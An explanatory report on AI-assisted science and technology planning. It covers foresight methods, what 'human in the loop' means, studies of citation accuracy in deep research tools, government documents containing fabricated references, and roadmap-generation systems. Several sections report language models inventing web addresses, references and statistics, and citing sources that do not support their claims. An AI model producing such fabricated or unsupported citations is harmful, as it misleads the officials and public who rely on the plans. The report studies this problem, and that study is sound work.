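# Human-in-the-Loop AI for Science and Technology Planning: Benefits and Failure Modes

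## How science and technology plans are made and where AI enters

Science and technology planning means deciding which research problems and technologies an institution or country will pursue, in what order and with what resources. Governments do it when they set priorities for public research money, funding agencies when they choose themes for grants, and laboratories and companies when they assign staff and equipment to projects. The outcome is usually a document, such as a national strategy, a list of critical technologies, a roadmap or a panel's ranked recommendations. Producing one involves a lot of reading, sorting, summarising and consulting specialists, and often takes months. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write, summarise and answer questions in natural language, can now do some of this work. Their advocates claim they can cut the process from months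 to hours, but how much time they can save depends on which steps take up those months.

### What a plan contains and who uses it

A recent example is the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), a 24-page document issued in mid-August by the president's science office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It is the first White House document with that title since 1995, according to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026). Administrations in between put similar material into their general security strategies or into separate memos.

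Under the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare* (2023), the president, acting through OSTP, must send Congress a science and technology strategy within 90 days of each National Security Strategy, the broader statement of a president's security aims. OSTP must coordinate with the National Security Council, two other White House bodies and the agency heads it considers relevant, and must consult partners outside government as it sees fit. As far as practicable, the strategy must contain objectives, tasks, metrics and milestones for each agency; research priorities for the near, medium and long term; and plans for protecting research from theft and for working with allies.

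Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) describes four tiers of priorities. The top tier is undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy, though the White House wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space and only "competitive advantage" in AI. The second tier covers air power, long-range strike, and the systems for command, communications and surveillance. The third is a dozen "key enabling technologies" such as semiconductors, hypersonics and nuclear energy. The last covers technologies whose security implications are still uncertain, namely biotechnology, quantum technology and artificial general intelligence (AI that could outthink people in general, not just at one task).

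An appendix lists 14 critical technology areas with their subfields. The list is broad, running from particle beams to neurotechnologies to hardened operating systems for consumers, so OSTP's choices show more clearly in what it removed. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* counted 18 areas in the previous edition, from February 2024, and found that data centers, batteries, gas turbine engines and augmented reality had been removed. The outlet links the removal of data centers to the strategy's guidance that agencies should complement private investment, not compete with it. That link is an inference, but a reasonable one because private companies are building so many data centers.

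The users are mostly other officials. Tom's Hardware reports that federal agencies use the list when they write export controls, screen foreign investment, vet research proposals and set research budgets. MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* adds that agencies must align their own security research plans with the strategy, and that OSTP and the National Security Council will coordinate more detailed plans for particular technologies. A separate memorandum sets budget priorities for fiscal year 2028. A plan of this kind therefore spends no money itself but takes effect through subordinate and parallel documents, each of which people must also draft, debate and sign.

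By law, the companion strategy was due within 90 days after the White House transmitted its 2025 National Security Strategy. Even if the White House had done so on the last day of 2025, the deadline would have been the end of March 2026. The companion strategy came out in August, at least four months late.

### The traditional methods and why they take months

Planners have a set of methods for turning an open question into a list of priorities. Most come from foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions.

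Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. An analyst might go through journals, patents and conference programmes, log whatever looks new, and then search the log for patterns. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, guidance for British civil servants, mentions structured workshops, expert consultations and databases of signals as possible forms. The search is slow because most of what an analyst reads turns out not to matter, and nobody can tell at the outset which items will.

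A Delphi survey questions experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's earlier answers in each new round. A participant who sees that her predicted date for a working fusion plant is ten years from the median can revise it or explain why she won't. Anonymity keeps a senior professor from settling the matter by rank. Each round requires preparing a questionnaire, waiting for replies, sending reminders and analyzing the answers, so a three-round survey can take months before anyone starts writing the plan.

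In scenario work, a group describes several plausible futures and examines how a policy would fare in each. The Government Analysis Function points out that scenarios are meant to explore how trends and uncertainties might interact, not to predict the future. The group typically picks the few uncertainties that matter most and combines their possible outcomes into three or four scenarios. A research programme that helps in only one scenario looks weaker than one that helps in most. Getting people from different fields to agree on which uncertainties matter is usually the hard part.

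Roadmapping works backwards from a goal to identify the intermediate results it needs, their order and their dependencies. According to the International Energy Agency's manual *Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2014), a roadmap should include goals, dated milestones, gaps and barriers, actions to overcome them, and a timeline of priorities. Its sample goal is a 25% gain in the energy efficiency of commercial buildings in ten years, with a milestone of 2% a year for the first five. This leaves more than half of the gain for the second five years, which a roadmap should make clear. Anyone should be able to trace a single project back through this structure to the goal it serves.

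Priority-setting panels bring specialists together to compare the claims of different fields. The best known are the American decadal surveys, in which the National Academies, a body that advises the government on science, recommend what astronomers and other researchers should pursue over the next ten years. *Determining Research Priorities for Astronomy Using Machine Learning* (Thomas, Thronson and colleagues, 2022) describes an arrangement that has stayed much the same for half a century, in which large specialty panels support a steering committee of about two dozen members. The panels read the literature and the white papers that astronomers submit to argue for their projects, and the committee turns this material into one set of priorities for NASA and the other funding agencies.

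The IEA estimates that developing a roadmap takes 6 to 18 months on average. Preparation takes one or two months, and so does agreeing on the long-term vision. The remaining four to fourteen months are spent on expert workshops, drafting, and cycles of review and consultation.

Writing is a small part of making a plan. Organisers have to find experts, check them for conflicts of interest and agree on dates. They send out a draft for comment and get back contradictory demands. Then every department with a stake in the plan sends it up its own chain for approval. The National Science and Technology Council's *A 21st Century Science, Technology, and Innovation Strategy for America's National Security* (2016), a forerunner of the 2026 strategy, opens with a letter that credits input from and deliberation among the science offices of all the departments with a national security mission.

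Some of the delay is useful. The IEA warns that wider participation makes a roadmap slower and more expensive to produce, but also finds that it lowers the chance of missing a major problem and that participants already know the plan and are readier to carry it out. In its manual, the IEA calls the process "often as important as the resulting document". Sound data and analysis have a supporting role, and the more elaborate modelling is optional.

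AI can reduce the labour time of planning (the hours people work on a plan) without shortening its cycle time (the calendar time from the start of planning to the decision). For example, a model that reads ten thousand abstracts overnight saves labour, but planners may still have to wait six weeks for a ministry to answer a letter.

### Five phases

Planning methods follow much the same order of work. The British government's *The Futures Toolkit* starts with a scoping question and then groups its tools under three more: what is changing (Delphi and horizon scanning), what that means for us (scenarios), and what to do now (policy stress-testing and roadmapping). If judging options counts as a separate phase, planning has five phases, which are scope, scan, analyse, assess and act. In the table, a candidate is a research direction, question or project that planners are considering for the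 plan. A simulated expert is a language model instructed to answer or vote as a specialist with a stated background.

| Phase | What planners have to settle | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The question, the time horizon, what lies outside the plan | Draft and test versions of the question; suggest combinations of methods |
| Scan | Which sources to search, which signals to keep | Collect documents, detect signals, summarise |
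| Analyse | What the evidence means and which candidates follow from it | Cluster trends, map dependencies, draft scenarios, candidates and roadmaps |
| Assess | Which candidates are better, and by what criteria | Score and rank candidates, stress-test them, answer as simulated experts |
| Act | What to fund, who is responsible, when to revise | Draft the text, prepare charts for decision-makers, screen proposals, track progress |

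Analysis and assessment are easy to confuse, and fluent reports often blend them. Analysis might show that the number of papers on solid-state batteries is growing and that progress depends on solving one interface problem. Deciding whether to fund work on that problem ahead of a vaccine platform requires assessment, because evidence about batteries alone cannot settle the choice.

Several of these uses already exist. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a white paper by the World Economic Forum and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a few teams that have AI tools for scoping and testing the research question, choosing methods, detecting signals, building scenarios and communicating the result. For the act phase, the 2026 American strategy calls for automated security vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according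 to MeriTalk. These examples don't establish whether the output is good, which is a separate question for each phase.

The phases are also less orderly in practice than in a table. A scan may turn up something that changes the question, and planners revise a finished roadmap every two to five years, according to the IEA.

### What "human in the loop" means

People who propose using AI for planning nearly always say that a human will stay in the loop. Unless the phrase is defined strictly, it could describe any process. A human is in the loop when a process cannot pass certain points until a person has supplied, changed or approved something.

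Whether a person is in the loop depends on what happens when they do nothing. Suppose a model has drafted forty candidates for a funding agency, and the software will not rank them until a programme manager releases the list. If she does nothing, the work stops, so she is in the loop. If the software also waits for her at every later step, she approves each step.

Now suppose the list goes on to the ranking automatically, while the manager watches and can halt or correct the run. The ranking happens even if she is on holiday. Engineers often call this kind of monitoring "human on the loop", and its protection depends on her noticing a fault in time.

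Or suppose she gets only the top ten and a covering note. She can still reject the list, but she can't see the thirty candidates the model dropped or whatever it left out when it drew up the forty.

The label therefore applies to a point in the process, not to the plan as a whole. A minister who must sign a strategy is in the loop in the act phase. If models chose the sources, grouped the findings and ranked the options without stopping for human approval, the minister decided only whether to accept the resulting plan, and no person chose the alternatives to it. A team could also let a scan run under light monitoring but require approval wherever the scan would drop a candidate. The definition concerns control rather than attention, so a manager who approves forty candidates after ten seconds is fully in the loop, however little she has read.

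### From topic models to language models

The idea of using AI in a major planning exercise predates the current generation of chatbots. In 2019, as the National Academies prepared the Astro2020 astronomy survey, a group mostly from NASA proposed it in a white paper, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Science Prioritization for Astro2020* (Thomas, Thronson and colleagues, 2019). The paper argued that panelists could no longer know their field from experience and a few leading journals, because the scientific literature was growing by about 8 to 9% a year and so doubling every eight or nine years.

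The group wanted software to take in journals, mission statistics, activity in open-source code repositories, the white papers, and the costs of proposed projects. Panelists would receive narrative summaries, citation statistics by topic, and lists of topics with high impact in total and per dollar. Algorithms find correlations but generally cannot tell cause from chance, so the panelists would judge causes and make the decisions. The group also warned against ranking missions outright. They called a human in the loop "vital" to the acceptance and success of AI, but did not say at which points a person would have to approve anything. Their own demonstration was very small. It grouped astronomy papers into six topics, and they had not tried to pick a representative sample.

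The proposal included a fairer test: run the method on literature from before the 2010 survey and compare the output with what that survey recommended. Thomas and colleagues reported the result in 2022. They took about 85,000 abstracts from leading journals between 1998 and 2010 and fed them to a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of terms that tend to occur together and treats each abstract as a mixture of those topics. Adding up a topic's share in every abstract gives its "counts". They then scored each topic by

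research interest = (annual growth rate + 0.1) × counts.

The added 0.1 gives flat topics a score based on their size. A flat topic with counts of 200 scores 20, the same as a topic half that size that grows by 10% a year. A topic shrinking by 10% a year scores zero regardless of its size.

The scores correlated at about 0.6 with the space that topics got in the science chapters of the 2010 survey, and to a similar degree with the white papers that astronomers had submitted. This correlation is moderate and leaves well over half of the variation unexplained. It arises because the panels wrote about what astronomers were already publishing on, which the model detected, so it doesn't show whether the panels chose well. A topic's growth alone, not its size, correlated with how often its papers were later cited (about 0.7). Thomas and colleagues therefore suspect that the survey leans towards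 established research and may underrate fast-growing fields.

A topic model produces clusters and numbers, and someone with training has to build and interpret it. Without that training, a planner can ask a language model in plain words for a summary, a scenario, ten objections to a draft or a ranking with reasons. This is why the use of AI has spread from the scan to all five phases, and to people who have never built a model.

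### What practitioners use and what they distrust

For a white paper, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries in mid-2025. The experts worked in government, business, universities and civil society, and two-thirds already used AI in their work. They were well-connected specialists drawn from three professional networks, so the figure may not hold for planning offices in general.

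Among AI users, 69% applied it to trend analysis or clustering, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning. Of the five phases, these uses fall under scanning and analysing. The survey did not offer ranking priorities as an answer, so it does not show how many people used AI in the assess phase. About half of the respondents (51%) relied on off-the-shelf tools, mainly general assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT, and only 12% on customised ones.

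Most practitioners use AI in early research, to gather and organise material and make a first synthesis. The white paper estimates that AI speeds up this stage by about 10 to 15%, far less than would be needed to turn months of work into hours. Others use a model to suggest scenarios and criticise the team's ideas. Very few have built AI into the whole process, with agents that collect and analyse documents continuously.

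Among people who had used AI in foresight, 43% rated it highly useful or essential and another 47% moderately useful. Among those who had not used it, the figures were 16% and 33%. The World Economic Forum interprets this gap as a sign that experience changes minds. It may, but the gap would probably appear even if experience changed nobody's opinion, because people who found the tools useless have presumably stopped using them and people who expected little never started.

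The most frequently mentioned benefit was saving time (39%), followed by processing large amounts of data (17%) and generating ideas (12%). Concerns about quality and trustworthiness came from 30%, who described the output as unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% objected that they could not see a model's sources or reasoning, and that checking them turned the exercise into an audit. One in ten mentioned bias from material that is mostly English-language, Western and historical. These percentages show how often each theme came up in people's answers, so the 70% who did not raise concerns about quality do not necessarily trust the output.

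Respondents doubted that a system built on existing knowledge could find the improbable signals and disruptions that planners most need to hear about. This is a professional opinion rather than a measurement, and it was formed largely on the general-purpose tools of mid-2025. Still, it comes from a group that mostly likes the technology. When asked about the next five years, only 6% saw a very high risk that AI would undermine their practice, and 65% thought the risk would depend on how people design, govern and apply it.

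Respondents in government, which writes many of these plans, were the least comfortable with AI. In the public sector, 53% believed they had the skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector. Confidentiality rules also keep public-sector staff from putting sensitive internal documents into AI tools. Among all respondents already using AI for foresight, only 27% reported that their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it.

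## Scanning and summarising the evidence

Suppose an energy ministry is deciding which battery technologies to fund over the next ten years. There are tens of thousands of relevant papers, patents and company announcements, and its staff can read only a small fraction of them. Summarising them with software typically takes six steps. Someone chooses the sources, and the software then retrieves documents, turns the text into numbers, groups similar passages and removes duplicates, extracts claims, and writes a summary. Every step loses some information, which later steps usually cannot recover.

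### From sources to summary

The first step turns the planning question into a list of databases, journals and websites to search. A mistake here can exclude a whole body of evidence. If the ministry searches only academic journals, it will miss most of what manufacturers know. Some organisations leave this step to people. At Siemens, staff chose all the sources before they used AI.

The usual difficulty in searching for documents is that sources use different terms for the same thing. One company may write "solid electrolyte" where another writes "ceramic separator", and a search for either phrase misses documents that use only the other. Verma, Sharma and Singh (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Patent and Market Intelligence*, describe a patent-search platform in which a language model restates the problem from several angles and generates a query for each. The platform also removes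 duplicate patents and tags materials, methods and inventors. This is the developers' account of their own product, not an independent test. The extra queries can still miss relevant documents, and they return more irrelevant ones.

Next, the software cuts the documents into passages, and a model converts each passage into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the model so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of how similar two vectors a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

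similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

If each vector had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of zero. Comparing vectors lets the software match passages that share no words. But a vector mainly captures what a passage is about. A report that a coating prevented short circuits and a report that it failed to prevent them can have very similar vectors, although a planner would draw opposite conclusions from them.

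Clustering groups passages with similar vectors and labels each group with words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere. Removing duplicates matters because thirty websites may reprint the same press release, which makes one announcement look like a trend. But if the threshold for counting passages as duplicates is too loose, the software merges two laboratories' independent confirmations of a result into one. Some clustering methods also set aside passages that fit no group, which is a problem for horizon scanning because the first sign of a new development may well be a passage that resembles nothing else.

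Extraction turns passages into short records of who found what, with which material, and when. These records tend to omit the test conditions. For example, a battery that lasted a thousand cycles in a coin-sized cell at 60 °C may be recorded only as having lasted a thousand cycles. The summary then compresses hundreds of records into a few pages with citations, and can lose disagreements between sources and the link between a claim and its source.

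*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured where errors arise in three open-source deep research systems, in which several language-model agents search the web, pass notes to one another and write a long report with citations. The researchers sampled each agent's output and checked it against what that agent had received, counting unsupported claims and faulty citations as mistakes. Agents that summarised or excerpted one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the samples. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the documents from a search together had a mistake rate of 62%, and the agent that turned this material into research notes got 71% of its sentences wrong. AI-Q also used a weaker model for its research notes than for the final report, so merging documents may not be the only cause. Still, a planner would do well to have a model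 summarise documents one by one before it combines them.

### Two tests on planning material

In *Generative AI for Strategic Plan Development*, Ponnock (2025) tested whether clustering could recover the themes of a real plan from the Office of Legacy Management, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after former nuclear sites. Ponnock took reports on the department by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and split them into single pages. Ponnock then clustered the pages with BERTopic, which used vectors and produced 347 topics, and with a second method that used word counts.

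Ponnock then compared the topics with six "vision elements" in the published plan, which describe the future the office wants, and rated each match as weak, medium or strong. Each element had six to eight matches. BERTopic produced 33 of the 42 matches. About a quarter of those 33 were strong and nearly half were weak. Ponnock concludes that such methods can help generate a plan's vision.

The evidence for this is thin. Ponnock did the ratings and did not compare the topics with another agency's plan to see how many would match by chance. Among 347 topics from audits of a department, a few will resemble almost any statement about that department. More importantly, at least nine in ten of BERTopic's topics matched nothing in the plan. Ponnock could pick out the useful ones by comparing them with the finished plan, which a planner starting from scratch doesn't have. The topics also overlapped,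 and four of the 20 largest concerned budgets or funding. The work dates from August 2023, and a current language model would surely write better labels, but it would still need some basis for choosing among hundreds of themes.

The other test, reported in *Human Interactions with Artificial Intelligences* (Southwell, Rainie and colleagues, 2026), started from an expert summit in North Carolina in September 2025. There, 178 people in 23 groups discussed which questions about humans and AI most need research. Four teams of analysts then used AI tools to turn the same file of notes into research agendas.

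The teams' agendas differed considerably. On health, one team asked how to make AI tools transparent and trustworthy while keeping them accessible to underserved people. Another wrote a rubric with seven criteria and had GPT-5 score every question from the meeting. One of the two winning questions was which prompting practices best reduce bias in health research. A third team, after many rounds with ChatGPT, asked whether scheduling tools at community health centres change how many patients complete their referrals. The fourth team's analyst, who used Claude, focused on clinicians' autonomy and the pressure for profit. Equity and transparency recurred across teams, but a funder would plan a different programme depending on which agenda they saw. Every team used AI, so the exercise can't show whether unaided analysts would have agreed more closely. The team with the rubric warned that its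 method may favour questions that are easy to measure.

The first team also produced a same-day version in 30 minutes, so that participants could see it before they left. Two members used AI tools, and a third read all the responses as a check. But three groups sent in their forms late, and the team started without noticing they were missing. Some participants complained that the synthesis had missed their discussions. The third member could compare the AI's themes only with the responses in the file, which didn't include those from the three late groups.

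### How often citations fail

A planner who receives a summary with links will probably assume that the pages exist and support the text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the pages exist, using ten commercial systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. The researchers counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of it. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these addresses may have been real. Deep research agents had a higher rate of invented addresses than chatbots with web search (10.7% against 4.8%), but the whole difference was due to Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

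Invented web addresses are fairly easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of dead addresses fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A much smaller model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

It is harder to establish whether a real page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models write reports and checked each citation in three ways. The table shows some of the results.

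| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The scoring was strict, which lowers the figures in the last column. The language model acting as judge gave no credit when it was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage was treated as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Even so, 48% would need a large upward correction to be reassuring. A quick check misleads because, as the first two columns show, someone who clicks on a few links will find working pages about the right subject nearly every time.

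Onweller and colleagues found that the claims in AI-written reports were less well supported when models searched more. They let two models use their search tools between 2 and 150 times per report. Support for GPT-5.4's claims fell from 79% to 17%, with most of the drop in the first ten uses, and support for Claude Opus 4.6's claims fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, though longer searches may also lead a model to attempt more obscure claims. Either way, the decline is a problem for planners, because the main reason to use AI for a scan is to cover more material than people can read. An early benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), had already shown signs of this problem. Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any rival, but Perplexity's agent cited more accurately.

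Hirsch and colleagues measured what share of the claims in three systems' reports had citations that supported them. The shares were 59%, 29% and 7%. The system that scored 7% ran on a small model and often invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources. It was still competitive with the second system on a standard score for report quality, so a report being well written is not evidence that its citations are sound.

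All three studies used questions from *DeepResearch Bench*, which covers general research topics, and none of them includes the newest models, which may do better. The rates for an actual technology scan could be higher or lower. Rao and colleagues found that the share of dead links varied by field, from 5% in business to 11% in theology.

A citation can also be real and accurate but still poor evidence. In the same study, 18% of GPT-5.1's citations pointed to Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post. Sources can be outdated too, and a summary can easily present a 2021 estimate of battery costs as current. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that the agent was searching a partly outdated index.

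### Fabricated references in official documents

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. News24 then reported that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist. The references named real journals, whose editors confirmed that the articles did not exist, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026), and his department suspended two officials.

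iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé* adds that the department learned of the problem from the press and that nobody had disclosed the use of AI in the drafting. The department set up an expert panel to authenticate the references and guide a new version. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 12 June, two days after the public comment period should have ended. In September Malatsi promised a new draft by March, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. That would be about eleven months after the first one came out. If AI saved the drafters a few days, the country lost far more than that.

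South Africa's Department of Home Affairs had a similar problem with a white paper on citizenship and immigration. iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* reports that News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in it. No sentence in the text cited them, and the department argued that its policy was therefore unaffected. That may be true, but it also means the reference list never supported the policy.

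References that appear to be invented have turned up in US grant documents. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled grants for more than 50 programmes on preventing teenage pregnancy and wrote new requirements that emphasised abstinence. A federal judge, Christopher Cooper, blocked the requirements in August. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that the grant documents cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals named. Cooper called this a hallmark of AI, but he was inferring that from the pattern and made no finding about how officials wrote the documents. His reasoning also rested on the department's failure to give any explanation or evidence for requiring abstinence programmes everywhere, as The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* reports.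 His order is temporary, and Langreo (2026), in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*, notes that it did not restore the cancelled grants.

The same department had led the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025. The Washington Post found that several of the studies it cited did not exist and that at least 21 of its 522 footnotes led to dead pages. Some web addresses contained a marker associated with ChatGPT. The White House called the errors "formatting issues" and posted a revised version within hours, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*.

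iAfrica's round-up also covers two reports by the consultancy Deloitte. The Australian Financial Review raised concerns in August 2025 about a report for Australia's employment department, and academics said that it contained fake references and quotations. Deloitte acknowledged that generative AI had caused errors in the citations, published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. In November a Canadian outlet, The Independent, found false citations in a 526-page health care report that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte corrected that one too, and Canadian contracts now require bidders to disclose how they intend to use AI.

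In all these cases, outsiders exposed the errors after the authors had checked and missed them or had not checked at all. Nobody knows how many other documents contain invented references that no journalist has looked up. Invented references are also the easiest kind of faulty reference to expose, because a search of the journal shows whether the paper exists. The tests of deep research tools suggest that real sources that don't support the claim are much more common, and finding those requires reading the source.

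### What nobody published

Even when every citation is accurate, a scan can cover only material recorded in a form the software can access. If twenty laboratories try a new electrode and only the two that succeed publish, the scan finds two good results and no failures, so a 10% success rate looks like 100%. The model also cannot distinguish an idea that nobody has tried from one that many people tried and dropped without publishing.

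Commercial and classified work leaves similar gaps. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, and companies keep many methods secret instead of patenting them. The platform Verma and colleagues describe searches for products and competitors as well as patents, which helps only once a company is selling something. For a plan like the 2026 American strategy, which puts undersea warfare in its top tier, much of the best evidence is classified.

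Language is the easiest gap to narrow. Much of the battery industry is in East Asia, and a scan of English sources will pick up its work late or not at all. Language models can translate Chinese, Japanese and Korean documents well enough for a first sorting, if someone has included those sources in the scan. To learn about unpublished failures, planners mostly have to ask the people who were there, which is one reason to keep expert workshops even when a model has scanned the literature.

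### Tracing claims to passages

The usual remedy for bad citations is source-level traceability, which links each claim in a summary to the exact passage that supports it, rather than only to a document or web address. The software stores the passage and its location when it extracts a claim, and keeps them unchanged through every later step. A simple program can then confirm that the passage appears in the document, and a person can compare the claim with the passage without reading the whole document. This check would also have flagged the Home Affairs reference list immediately, because no claim was linked to any of its entries.

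Hirsch and colleagues tried part of this in AI-Q, where the agent that writes the final report normally works from other agents' research notes. Replacing the notes with excerpts from the original pages raised the share of claims with supporting citations from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of accurate citations from 87.6% to 94.1%. The first gain is not much larger than the margin of error, and an instruction not to use uncited information produced a gain of about the same size. With either change, roughly three in ten claims still lacked proper support, so traceability makes errors easier to find but leaves many of them in the text.

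Someone then has to check the claims. The graduate students who validated the method of Hirsch and colleagues needed about ten minutes per sentence, and Google's agent cited 113 web addresses per report in the test by Rao and colleagues. At that pace, checking one claim per address would take nearly 19 hours per report. The students had to search everything an agent had received, so comparing a claim with a single passage should be faster, but even three minutes per claim adds up to more than five hours. A language model can do a first pass. The one Hirsch and colleagues used gave the same verdict as people in 76% of cases.

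Tracing a claim to its source also doesn't show whether the source is right. ABP Live cites a study in *Nature* which found that over 2.5% of papers published in 2025 contained at least one possibly invented reference, up from 0.3% in 2024. A claim can therefore be traced to a real passage in a real paper that itself relies on an invented reference. The conclusions that matter most to planners often can't be traced to any passage. For example, the conclusion that sodium-ion batteries are ready for public funding might rest on a dozen findings about cost and durability, plus a judgement, found in no source, about what else the money could buy.

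Tracing a summary's themes back to their sources also does not reveal what the summary omits. An auditor could have found support in the notes for every theme in the North Carolina team's 30-minute synthesis without learning that three groups were missing. To discover that, the auditor would have had to count the forms and compare the total with the number of groups in the room.

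## Generating research directions and roadmaps

A scan might leave the energy ministry with several hundred findings about batteries, which someone then has to turn into candidate research directions. In a workshop, specialists propose directions based on what they know and have already tried. A language model can write a hundred candidates in less time than it takes to organize a workshop. Their usefulness depends on their quality and on how much they differ from one another and from what the specialists would have proposed anyway.

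### From a prompt to a list of candidates

The simplest method is to give a model the planning question, the time horizon and evidence from the scan in a single prompt, and to request candidate directions in a fixed form. Each candidate might include a problem, a reason to work on it now, an approach and a first experiment. Without a fixed form, the model may return headings like "solid-state batteries", which the ministry could have listed without a model.

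Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. To get a longer and, ideally, more varied list of research directions, planners can run a prompt a hundred times and remove the duplicates, vary it (one run about cost, another about recycling), or give it to models from several companies. They can also use computing time to try to improve each direction, by having one model criticise a draft and another revise it.

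### Critique and revision in RoadMapper

*RoadMapper* (2026) describes a system that relies mainly on critique. It takes a research problem and produces a roadmap in five stages, using language-model agents with different instructions:

1. **First draft.** An agent turns the problem into an outline of tasks and subtasks.
2. **Added knowledge.** Another agent searches a library of 8,436 "skill points", which are short descriptions of techniques from dissertations. It retrieves up to 30 that resemble the problem and inserts the useful ones as steps.
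3. **Critique.** One agent checks whether each subtask serves the task above it and whether the order makes sense. Another looks for tasks that are too broad or split too finely.
4. **Revision.** An agent rewrites the outline to follow these suggestions.
5. **Evaluation.** A model scores the result out of 100. At 80 the system stops, and below that it goes back to critique, for at most five rounds.

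The developers trained the evaluating model on assessments that seven experts had voted for. The loop averaged about one and a half rounds with the two models they measured.

For the test, they took 1,705 research problems from master's and doctoral dissertations in ten fields, and experts wrote a reference roadmap for each with help from a language model. Four scores compare the system's roadmap with the reference, and two of them concern only its shape. For the number of subtasks per task, the score is

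(1 − |reference − output| / reference) × 100.

On one of the three scores, a roadmap gets 67 if it has four subtasks per task and the reference has three, regardless of what the tasks are. GPT-4o mini assigned the other two scores by judging the roadmap's logic and its coverage of key steps.

The system raised the average score of each of the 11 models tested, for example from 72 to 80 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On 100 problems, seven experts compared the system's roadmaps with those from a single prompt, without knowing which was which, and preferred the system's in 86.

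With Llama 3.3 70B, the full system scored about 10 points higher on key steps than a single prompt did. Removing the agent that uses the library eliminated almost 6 of those points. Some of this gain may come from leaked answers. The library's size matches five skill points from each of the 1,705 dissertations, and the paper mentions no step that excludes the dissertation behind the current problem. If that dissertation is included, a search for techniques that resemble the problem would return pieces of the answer.

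The developers also claim that the system saves over 84% of the design time that human experts need. They chart the comparison but don't explain who the experts were or how their time was measured. All the automated methods they tried were much faster than the experts, so most of the saving comes from using a model, rather than from this system in particular.

The claim also concerns a narrow kind of roadmap, an outline of task titles for solving one research problem. It lacks the dated milestones and barriers that the IEA asks for in its manual, and since each task sits under a single parent, it can't show that two branches depend on the same result. An outline like this could help a laboratory break down a project it has already chosen, but the ministry still has to choose one.

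### Comparing proposals with the next year's research

Testing whether a model can find directions worth pursuing is harder, because nobody has a reference answer. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used later papers as a substitute. They had AI agents write research proposals from the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (AI systems that predict how an environment will respond to actions). They then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that appeared in those areas between January and August 2026.

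Each agent had up to 20 steps to search the literature and to draft and submit one proposal. Some agents were given only their area, and others also got a topic. A third group got a map of the area's most common tasks and methods, and a fourth got a topic and access to proposals that other agents had written earlier. Across six language models and several follow-up tests, the agents produced more than 90,000 proposals.

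A language model compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals on five items: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Each item has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that agree with some other 2026 paper on that item, so rarer agreements count for more. In machine learning systems, agreeing on an approach counts almost four times as much as agreeing on a motivation.

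The researchers also scored the 2026 papers against one another to get a human level for comparison. That level was low, between 10.5% and 13.9% depending on the area, because scientists rarely publish the same idea twice. On average, the agents reached 26% of the human level on the literature they cited and only 18% on ideas.

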